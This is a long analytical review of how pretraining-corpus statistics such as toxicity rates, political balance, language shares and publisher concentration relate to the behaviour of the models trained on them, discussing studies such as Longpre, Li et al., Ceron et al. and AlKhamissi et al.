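Jigsaw also built Perspective for short comments. It scores only the first 501 characters of its input, roughly the opening paragraph of a long web page. Mendu and colleagues therefore split pages into 500-character chunks and took the highest score. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, 80% of the pages Perspective flagged were toxic, but it found only 51% of the toxic ones. It missed so many partly because Mendu and colleagues define toxicity differently, including health disinformation and guides to fraud.

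The scores have also changed over time, as Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement.

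### Dialect and mentions of identity

Some of the classifier's errors depend on who is writing, or about whom. In August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man", according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). Most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were abusive, so the classifier had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw disclosed the problem itself and later improved some of the scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite a more recent case in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

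Filtering also affects dialects unequally. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. By their counts, C4's word filter reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but removed 37% of the documents that a dialect classifier had labelled African American Language. The 37% figure is rough, because native speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the labelled documents they checked. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the filter's word list began as a way to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions.

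Filters also differ in what they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) looked at web sentences that name a person. A word-list filter removed 4.2% of those about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men, while Perspective removed about 0.1% of each.

A corpus's toxicity rate therefore partly measures whose writing it contains. The usual correction for a classifier's mistakes won't fix this, since it assumes the same error rates throughout the corpus. The problem gets worse when the same tool both filters the corpus and scores the model. If Perspective wrongly removes text in a dialect, the model will write less of that dialect, and Perspective will score the model as less toxic.

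### What filtering does to a base model

Despite that caveat, Longpre and colleagues' experiment is the natural place to start. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, removing the text above a different toxicity threshold for each. They measured toxic generation by having the models continue various prompts and scoring the output with Perspective. They measured toxicity identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and testing how well it recognised toxic text. The table gives the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

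| Text removed from C4 | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic 7.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Above 0.9 | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Within one corpus, the rate of toxic text predicts the base model's behaviour well. Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing toxic generation and preserving the model's ability to identify toxic text. They advise developers to protect identification because later training can curb toxic output. But the trade-off looks rather favourable to filtering. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cuts toxic generation by a third, while identification falls by less than 2% and question answering by about 2%. Some of the drop in question answering may come from having a quarter less data.

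The share of text flagged as toxic predicts a model's toxicity less well when something else about the corpus also changes. The model trained on the Pile was more toxic than the one trained on C4 on all three measures of generation, though the Pile has a smaller share of flagged text at four of the five thresholds. Filtering C4 for quality raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, even though the high-quality and low-quality text had similar toxicity scores. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

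### Adding 4chan on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how toxic pretraining data affects models after post-training. They used the architecture of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and trained each model on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two random seeds at each step. The 4chan text was added to the clean text instead of replacing it, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

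They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They used Perspective to score the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much each treatment damaged the model. Lower is better for every number in the table.

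| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
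| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Li and colleagues report that toxicity before treatment keeps rising up to a 20% share of 4chan data. After steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the clean model. After fine-tuning or DPO, it was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts.

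The steering results somewhat overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because the same nominal strength damages it more. Strong steering adds 0.61 to its loss and only 0.28 to the clean model's. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which result in similar losses. The 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 versus 19.82), but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.28 versus 13.33). The DPO results are better evidence of an advantage, because the losses are almost equal and the 4chan model's RTP score is less than half the clean model's.

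### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a network represents a feature of the text, such as its toxicity, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. Networks have more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Steering along one direction then disturbs every feature that overlaps with it. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other:

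E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. If three features in a plane are spread evenly, their lines are 60 degrees apart and each feature has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. The network could instead place two of them 20 degrees apart and the third 80 degrees from both. The third would then have an entanglement of only cos 80° ≈ 0.17, so changing the activation along its direction would barely affect the others.

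The hypothesis is that a model represents a feature along a more separate direction when the training data contains more examples of that feature. If so, a model trained on a corpus scrubbed of toxic text would represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with unrelated features, and a developer couldn't suppress toxicity without damaging those features too.

Li and colleagues first tested this on a toy transformer with a four-dimensional internal state. Three simple random processes generated its training sequences, giving 12 features to fit into four dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 here. The researchers made one process rare, and as they gradually added more of its data, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8. The result supports half of the hypothesis,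 that rare features are unusually entangled, but the common features are still far above the theoretical minimum.

For the real models, the researchers trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal activity. They fitted one to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, to distinguish toxic passages from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which is more useful for steering because steering acts on only 30 heads.

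The explanation also fits the recognition results of Longpre and colleagues, but it has gaps. The probes compared 0% with 25%, while steering worked best at 10%, so something other than a cleaner direction must account for the rebound above 10%. And if toxicity is less entangled in the 4chan model, steering at a given strength should do less collateral damage there, but it did more.

### Deleting, rewriting and labelling

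Filtering also performed poorly in Maini, Goyal and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, a different disposition from writing insults. They scored web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it, and gave every model safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

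| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations and context | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts on why such things are harmful | 20.0% |

The most heavily filtered corpus produced the worst model. Another version kept unsafe passages but scattered warning markers through them, which lowered the figure to about 8%. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning left it at about 30%. Every model had been close to zero before the mathematics training, so testing the assistants at that stage would have shown almost no difference between the corpora.

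Maini and colleagues also propose that developers publish a "data safety report card" with each corpus, giving the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases. The card would be useful documentation, but their own experiment gives a reason not to rank models by it. Of the corpora in the first two rows, the one with only text scored 0 would have the cleaner card, but it produced the less safe model.

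These results don't quite confirm Li and colleagues' claim. Most of the improvement came from adding good examples of how to handle harmful subjects, and a developer could add those while still removing the original toxic text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) supports rewriting more directly. It uses a language model to find the toxic passages in a corpus and rephrase them while keeping their meaning. For GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this reduced the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18.

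Filtering works much better for removing knowledge than for removing toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge and were hard to teach it afterward. The paper suggests that deleting a few documents is enough because such facts are precise and appear in few places. A tendency to be rude doesn't come from a small set of documents. If that is right, a low rate of dangerous technical text is good evidence that a model lacks a capability, but a low rate of toxic text is weaker evidence that it lacks a toxic disposition.

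### From a rate to a prediction

If a developer filters a corpus by removing whatever a toxicity classifier flags, and changes nothing else, it is fairly safe to predict that a base model trained on the filtered corpus will produce less text that the same classifier flags. Using toxicity rates to predict which of two unrelated corpora will produce the more toxic model is much riskier, as the Pile and C4 show.

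Without knowing the post-training, it is uncertain whether toxic text in the corpus will make an assistant more or less toxic. In Li and colleagues' DPO runs, the corpus that raised the base model's RTP score by 15 points lowered the final score by 17. Similar reversals have appeared in models trained on text about misaligned AI. It isn't clear how long such a benefit lasts. Li and colleagues didn't test whether later harmless fine-tuning brings the toxicity back, and the 4chan model has more toxicity that could return.

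The best share of toxic text could also be very different for a large model. The 25% mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan. If just 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens were toxic, it would see more toxic text than that. If a clean internal direction depends on the number of toxic examples, a large filtered corpus may already have plenty, and adding more would only make the base model worse. If it depends on their share, the 10% figure might apply to large models too. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because the number and the share grew together. Scale can change what filtering does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in training compute, and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. Nobody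 appears to have run the equivalent test for toxicity.

A corpus that is 10% 4chan does not necessarily have a toxicity rate of 10%. Li and colleagues treat the forum as almost completely toxic, which gives them precise control over the mixture, but not every post is abusive. The posts also share a distinctive style, and a model could learn to recognise toxicity partly by that style, which would make toxicity unusually easy to isolate and suppress. In the Pile, books have the highest Perspective toxicity scores, but their offensive passages appear within well-edited prose. It is an open question whether a model would form an equally distinct internal direction for toxicity from those passages.

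## Does the political balance of the corpus predict the opinions of the model?

Large English-language corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and the models trained on them mostly lean left too. The political leaning of the text also corresponds to the models' opinions on individual policies. But these corpora are so alike politically that a corpus the model wasn't trained on predicts its opinions about as well as the one it was trained on. A small experiment that deliberately changed the training text gives better evidence that political text changes a model's opinions.

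### Counting left and right

Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three model families: Olmo, Falcon 2 (trained on a filtered web crawl called RefinedWeb) and Pythia (trained on the Pile). In the revised version of the study, two language models labeled each document as left, right or neutral. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, the Pile has 2.55, and the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 has 6.28.

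These ratios describe a small part of each corpus. In the pretraining data of Olmo 2, the previous generation, 4.2% of documents leaned left, 1.5% leaned right, and the rest were neutral.

The ratios may also understate the leftward lean, because the classifiers recognise 59% of left-leaning news articles but 75% of right-leaning ones. If those rates held on Dolma 3 and the classifiers never labelled a neutral document as left- or right-leaning, the true ratio would be 1.77 × 0.75/0.59, or about 2.25.

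False positives could matter more. An earlier version of the study used a single classifier, which labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. In a set of entirely neutral articles, it would therefore have found about 2.6 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. The ratio it found in Olmo 2's pretraining data was 2.75. Its error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since it flagged only 4.2% of all documents as left-leaning. But the exact rate is unknown, so it is hard to say how much of the 2.75 ratio reflects the documents' politics rather than classifier errors.

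Counting documents by publisher doesn't require the classifier. Olmo 2's sample had 2,624 documents from left-leaning news outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, a ratio of 5.4. After Ceron and colleagues corrected for the skew in their list of outlets, the left's share was 59.3%, a ratio of 1.5. Both methods show a lean to the left, but its size depends heavily on the method.

### Eight policies

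To compare a corpus with a model, Ceron and colleagues gave each a stance score on eight policies. For a corpus, the score is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

where each term is a number of documents. A score of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. Neutral documents drop out, so 30 documents in favour and 10 against give a score of 0.5 whether the corpus has a hundred documents or a billion.

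The scores below follow from the study's document counts.

| Policy | Side that favours it | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Olmo 2 pretraining | Olmo 2 fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Left | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | Left | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | Left | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
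| Restricted migration | Right | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Law and order | Right | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Restrained public spending | Right | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.56 | −0.53 |
| Free-market economics | Right | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.42 |

To measure the models' opinions, they asked each model whether it agreed with 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires, which voters fill in to find the party closest to their views. They varied the prompt and also tested paraphrases, negations and opposites of the statements. If a model agrees with both a statement and its opposite, its answers reflect a tendency to agree rather than a stance.

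The earlier version of the study gives these correlations between the stances of models and of their training data:

| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 base model | Pretraining | 0.88 |
| Olmo 2 base model | Midtraining | 0.91 |
| Olmo 2 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.93 |
| Olmo 2 after DPO | Preference pairs | 0.93 |
| Olmo 2 final assistant | Preference pairs | 0.92 |
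| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.82 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.63 |

In the revised version, the correlation rises to 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, and the highest is 0.96, for Olmo 3. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, so it must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and Pythia's doesn't. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly −0.08 to 0.93 for Pythia and 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2, are too wide to justify ranking the models.

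The choice of policies is a bigger problem. The left favours four of them and the right favours the other four, so anything that leans left will have four high scores and four low ones. If a model took the left's side on every policy with equal force, its stances would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile, which is higher than the correlations for the real models trained on those corpora. A high correlation here therefore shows little more than that the model and the corpus both lean left.

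A stricter test would reverse the signs for the four right-wing policies, so that every score measures how far left the corpus or model is. A positive correlation would then mean that the model leans furthest left on the policies where its corpus does. The imaginary model would fail this test, because its scores would all be the same.

### A corpus the model never saw

If Falcon 2's opinions matched the Pile as well as they match RefinedWeb, the match with RefinedWeb would be poor evidence that Falcon 2 got its opinions from its own corpus in particular. Ceron and colleagues report correlations only between models and their own training data, but their other results are almost enough to infer how well Falcon 2's opinions match the Pile.

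The stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If a model has a correlation of *a* with one corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of *b* with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For Falcon 2, *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.997, so its correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, is between 0.84 and 0.91. Pythia's correlation with RefinedWeb, which it was not trained on either, is between 0.60 and 0.72. The models' correlations with their own corpora, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, are near the middle of those ranges.

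The corpus may still influence the model's opinions. If all corpora have the same politics and models absorb it, every model should match every corpus. But we'd expect the same result if the models' opinions came from some other shared source, or if the language models that label the documents biased the labels toward their own opinions.

Separating these explanations requires corpora with different political balances. Suppose corpus A scores 0.5 on the welfare state and corpus B scores 0.1. If the model trained on A also supports the welfare state more than the model trained on B, the models differ in the same direction as the corpora. Anything that affects both models equally, such as the wording of the questions, can't explain that difference. With one policy and two models, the match could be due to chance, so the test needs many policies and many models.

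Comparing RefinedWeb with the Pile can't show whether a corpus's political balance predicts a model's opinions, because their largest gap on any policy is 0.06, which is within sampling error. Olmo 2's pretraining data differs more from RefinedWeb, by 0.17 on the welfare state, but Olmo 2 and Falcon 2 also differ in ways unrelated to politics.

Model size could also affect political lean. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested open models on a German voting-advice questionnaire and found that larger models leaned further left, regardless of where their developers were based. But Ceron and colleagues found very similar patterns in Olmo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. If size does strengthen a model's lean, corpus statistics alone cannot account for that effect.

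### Supreme Court cases

Corpora have more room to differ on more specific questions. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on which political scientists had already surveyed the public. One case concerned whether states can prohibit in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic. The Court sided with the worshippers, as did 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

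They put each case to eight models 30 times, using six forms of the prompt. To find the positions of five corpora, they searched them for keywords from each case and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68.

The opinions of two versions of Olmo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. With 32 cases, the 95% interval for the 0.63 correlation is about 0.36 to 0.80, so there is clearly a relationship, but it is only moderately strong. Neither version's opinions correlated significantly with those of Democrats, Republicans or the public. This partly answers the worry about the eight policies, because a model that simply took the Democratic side on every case should have matched the Democrats.

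This study also compares models with corpora they aren't known to have been trained on. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma correlate significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. Neither company has disclosed its model's training data, which presumably includes much of the same web text. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, doesn't correlate significantly even with the corpora closest to its own training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that its training text in other languages may express different views.

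T0 fits the idea that a model follows its own corpus better. Of the five corpora, it correlates best with C4, the one closest to its training data, but the correlation isn't significant. C4 and the Pile also differ more from the other three corpora on these cases, and a good test needs that variation.

Xu and colleagues use a Williams test, which checks whether one variable correlates more strongly with a second than with a third. They find that GPT-4o and both versions of Olmo correlate significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the human groups. Using the same test to compare a model's correlation with its own corpus and with another model's corpus would address the mismatched-pair problem.

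Using Llama 3 as the judge creates another difficulty. If it tends to label ambiguous documents with the opinions it would generate itself, the opinions in all five corpora will seem typical of language models. The models would then match the corpora better than they match people, even if the documents were more evenly divided than its labels indicate.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) uses language models with assigned personas to label C4 text on 15 political topics. It finds a strong progressive lean on social topics such as abortion and gender equality, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the paper by the company OwnYourAI, reports that the correlation between the corpus and the model's answers was 0.56 for a small Llama model (p = 0.03) and 0.40 for a small Gemma model (p = 0.14). Only the first is statistically significant, and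 both are weaker than most of Ceron and colleagues' correlations.

The finding on economics seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found that their corpora lean against free-market policies about as strongly as they lean toward minority rights. The stance score may explain part of the discrepancy, because it leaves out neutral documents. If 1% of documents support a policy, 3% oppose it and 96% are neutral, the score is −0.5, although someone who read the whole collection might well call it balanced.

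### Changing the text on purpose

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, training each copy on one of six collections of text. The collections were about the same size, and each contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They removed hateful posts before training.

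They measured the result with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. A positive social score means conservative. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree".

Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and news changed it by 0.64.

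This is much better causal evidence than the correlations, because the altered versions of each model all started out the same. It shows that political text can change a model's answers, at least when the model is trained on that text last.

Feng and colleagues trained on collections drawn entirely from one side, so their experiment doesn't tell us how much a realistic change in a corpus would matter. About 64% of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 and 72% of those in the Pile are left-leaning, and partisan documents are only a few percent of either corpus. Going from one ratio to the other would be a tiny change by comparison.

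The gap between Reddit and news is also a problem for predicting opinions from the ratio of left to right documents. The two collections were similar in size and had the same political labels, yet Reddit had more than twice the effect on social values. Perhaps people on Reddit state their opinions more bluntly, or their posts look more like the test statements. Counting left and right documents would not capture either difference.

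### The part post-training plays

Olmo's base models lean left before any post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause. Ceron and colleagues take this as evidence that the lean forms in pretraining. They also found that the correlation between model and data rises only slightly at later stages, from 0.88 to 0.93 for Olmo 2.

That second finding is weaker than it looks, because the correlation wouldn't change even if post-training doubled every stance score. The fine-tuning data has more extreme scores than the pretraining data on most policies, such as 0.94 against 0.60 on environmental protection. Ceron and colleagues found somewhat stronger stances in the post-trained versions of Olmo 2, but they couldn't tell whether post-training had strengthened the model's opinions or just made its answers more consistent.

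The data from different training stages is also too similar for correlations to show how much each stage contributed to the model's opinions. Based on the same document counts, the stances in Olmo 2's pretraining data correlate at 0.93 with those in its fine-tuning data and at 0.99 with those in its preference data.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between Olmo's opinions and its post-training data, but their test could easily have missed a correlation as strong as the one with its pretraining corpus. They found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the fine-tuning data and 10 in the preference data. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, which is as high as Olmo's correlation with its pretraining corpus.

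Post-training can also shift a model's politics without political text. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, even after the researchers excluded explicitly political content from the training data. A simple model based on short word sequences didn't reproduce the pattern on most of the datasets, so superficial stylistic features probably aren't the main reason.

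A developer could therefore balance the left and right documents at every stage and still end up with an assistant that leans left. A batch of state-coordinated media could also change a model's answers about one government while hardly affecting the ratio of left to right documents.

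## What do the languages of a corpus and the concentration of its sources predict?

A language's share of the corpus helps predict how well a model handles that language, but it is a weak guide to the values the model expresses in it. For opinions about governments, who wrote the text seems to matter more. Models tend to give more favourable answers about a government in its country's language when that government controls the press. This influence may not show up in a figure for the whole corpus, because it may affect only one language or a few topics.

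### What a language share can predict

A language's share of a corpus is a reasonable guide to the model's competence in it relative to other languages in that corpus, because more text in a language means more training updates that improve the model's predictions in it. Share is less reliable for comparisons between corpora, because they differ in size. A language with 1% of a 6-trillion-token corpus has 60 billion tokens, while one with half of a 10-billion-token corpus has 5 billion. Models also transfer some of what they learn from one language to another, so the same amount of text may lead to greater competence if the corpus has plenty of text in a related language.

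The share may also indicate whose writing a model draws on. When asked a question in Arabic, a model is more likely to give an answer that resembles Arabic text, and people in Arab countries write most of that text. If their views differ from those of English speakers, the model might answer the same question differently in the two languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same political statements in 33 languages and found that their answers differed systematically by language.

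A language is only a rough stand-in for a community. Spanish text comes from some twenty countries, and many Egyptians write online in English. A more direct statistic is how often the corpus mentions a culture. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) had the open model OLMo-7B write about food and clothing in 110 cultures and traced the items it named back to its pretraining data. The model produced more memorised, culture-specific items for cultures that appear often in the corpus, and none for some rare ones. It also named items that are extremely common in the corpus, whichever culture it was writing about.

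### One survey in Arabic and English

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether models answer like the people who speak the language of the prompt. They took 30 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, family and work. They picked 303 Egyptian and 303 American respondents, matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to the models, asked them to answer as that person would, and compared their answers with the person's own.

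Their main score gives partial credit for a near miss. If a question has four ordered options and the model's answer is one step away from the person's, the error is 1/3 and the score is 67%. They left out questions that both members of a matched pair answered the same way, since these can't show which country a model resembles.

| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
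|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, trained mostly on English | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT-Chat, LLaMA-2-Chat with further Arabic and English training | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| mT0-XXL, trained on a more balanced mix of languages | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Every model matched the Americans better than the Egyptians. Prompting in Arabic improved the match with Egyptians by 1.5 to 3.3 points for three of the models but worsened it for LLaMA-2-Chat. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the drop to that model's lack of Arabic data. If so, prompting in a language can bring out its speakers' views only if the language makes up a large enough share of the corpus for the model to be competent in it. The gain for mT0-XXL may have little to do with Egyptian culture, because Arabic prompts improved its match with Americans by even more.

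The most useful comparison is between LLaMA-2-Chat and AceGPT-Chat, because AceGPT-Chat is a further-trained version of LLaMA-2-Chat. The extra training raised the match with Egyptians by only 1.5 points and lowered the match with Americans by 10.3, averaged over both prompt languages. The gap between the countries therefore narrowed mostly because the match with Americans got worse.

The Arabic training looks better if only exact matches count. The share of exact matches rose from 24.5% to 29.7% for Egyptians and fell from 36.7% to 27.7% for Americans. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the partial-credit score favors answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 70% and a model that always picks an extreme scores 50%, although each gives an exact match a fifth of the time.

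AceGPT's developers fine-tuned the model on Arabic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Arabic text from that of Arabic instructions. It is still better evidence than a comparison with GPT-3.5, which also differs in size and developer.

### Prompt language, stated country and post-training

Later studies have mostly tested finished assistants, so their results are hard to attribute to language shares alone. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with national cultural scores and found them closest to the United States. English-dominated corpora could explain this result, but so could the developers' post-training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that post-training plays a decisive part in the worldview a model expresses.

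Changing the language of the prompt has uneven effects. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that, of two OpenAI models prompted in Chinese, GPT-4.1 came close to Chinese values while GPT-4o remained closer to American ones. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts using Geert Hofstede's scales, which score national cultures on traits such as acceptance of hierarchy. The prompt language made no significant difference on most scales, but it did on two for a GPT model and two for a DeepSeek model.

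A user can also change the answers by naming a country, without changing the language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, telling the models which country's culture to adopt reduced the total distance from the American and Chinese scores by 18.7% with English instructions and by 4.9% with Chinese ones. The models could therefore give answers closer to Chinese values from an English prompt, so a small shift between languages doesn't mean the corpus lacks the relevant views.

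*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of language from that of naming a country by comparing prompts in the user's native language with English prompts that name the user's country. Anthropic's Claude was less individualist in the native language than in English (p = 0.017), while Google's Gemini was more individualist. If both companies train on broadly similar public text in those languages, the text alone can't explain this difference.

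*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) calculated the share of people in each country who were in favour of each topic, and found that these shares correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 for most pairs of countries. A model that reproduces one country's values will therefore correlate well with many others. As with two corpora that have nearly the same politics, a high correlation with one country is poor evidence that the model learned from that country's text in particular.

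### Training with a second language

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems, though the best recent one measures a model's internal representations rather than its survey answers. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*Double Trouble*, 2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. They tested whether the second language changes how a model represents English concepts. For example, a model might place "wedding dress" nearer to "white" or to "red" depending on its other language.

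Two separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so the researchers rotated one model's coordinates to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where each of 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. Models trained only on English also differ from one another by chance, so they subtracted the average difference between such models from each result.

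Adding a language must change either the amount of English or the total amount of training. The study therefore compared the two models once with the amount of English held fixed and once with the total held fixed, then repeated each comparison with different English documents for the two models.

| What the two models share | English documents | Median difference beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | The same | 0.16 |
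| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | The same | 0.53 |
| Total amount of training | Different | 0.32 |

In all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four designs), the difference exceeded the average difference between English-only models. Different second languages could also move the same concept in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the languages of a corpus affect how a small model represents English, even when the amount of English doesn't change.

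It is weaker evidence about values. The contrasts don't measure any culture's opinions, so a shift towards "collective" doesn't show that the model has adopted the views of people who speak the added language. The estimate of chance variation comes from only three pairs of models at each stage of training. The second language also made up half of the training, a far larger share than most languages have in a commercial corpus.

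### Concentration within one language

A language can depend on a few publishers even when the corpus as a whole does not. A low Herfindahl index (the sum of the publishers' squared shares) for the whole corpus can therefore hide a high one for a language. Suppose a language has a share *s* of the corpus, and a publisher supplies a share *p* of that language's text. The publisher's share of the corpus is *s* × *p*, and its squared share is *s*² × *p*². If no publisher works in two languages, adding these up gives

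index for the corpus = Σ (language's share)² × (index within the language)

Squaring the language's share gives small languages almost no weight. In an invented example, 99% of a corpus is English, split equally among 1,000 publishers, and 1% is in a smaller language. Three publishers supply 50%, 30% and 10% of the smaller language's text, and ten others supply 1% each.

| Text | Largest publisher's share | Three largest publishers' share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal publishers |
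|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0010 | 1,000 |
| Smaller language | 50% | 90% | 0.3510 | 2.8 |
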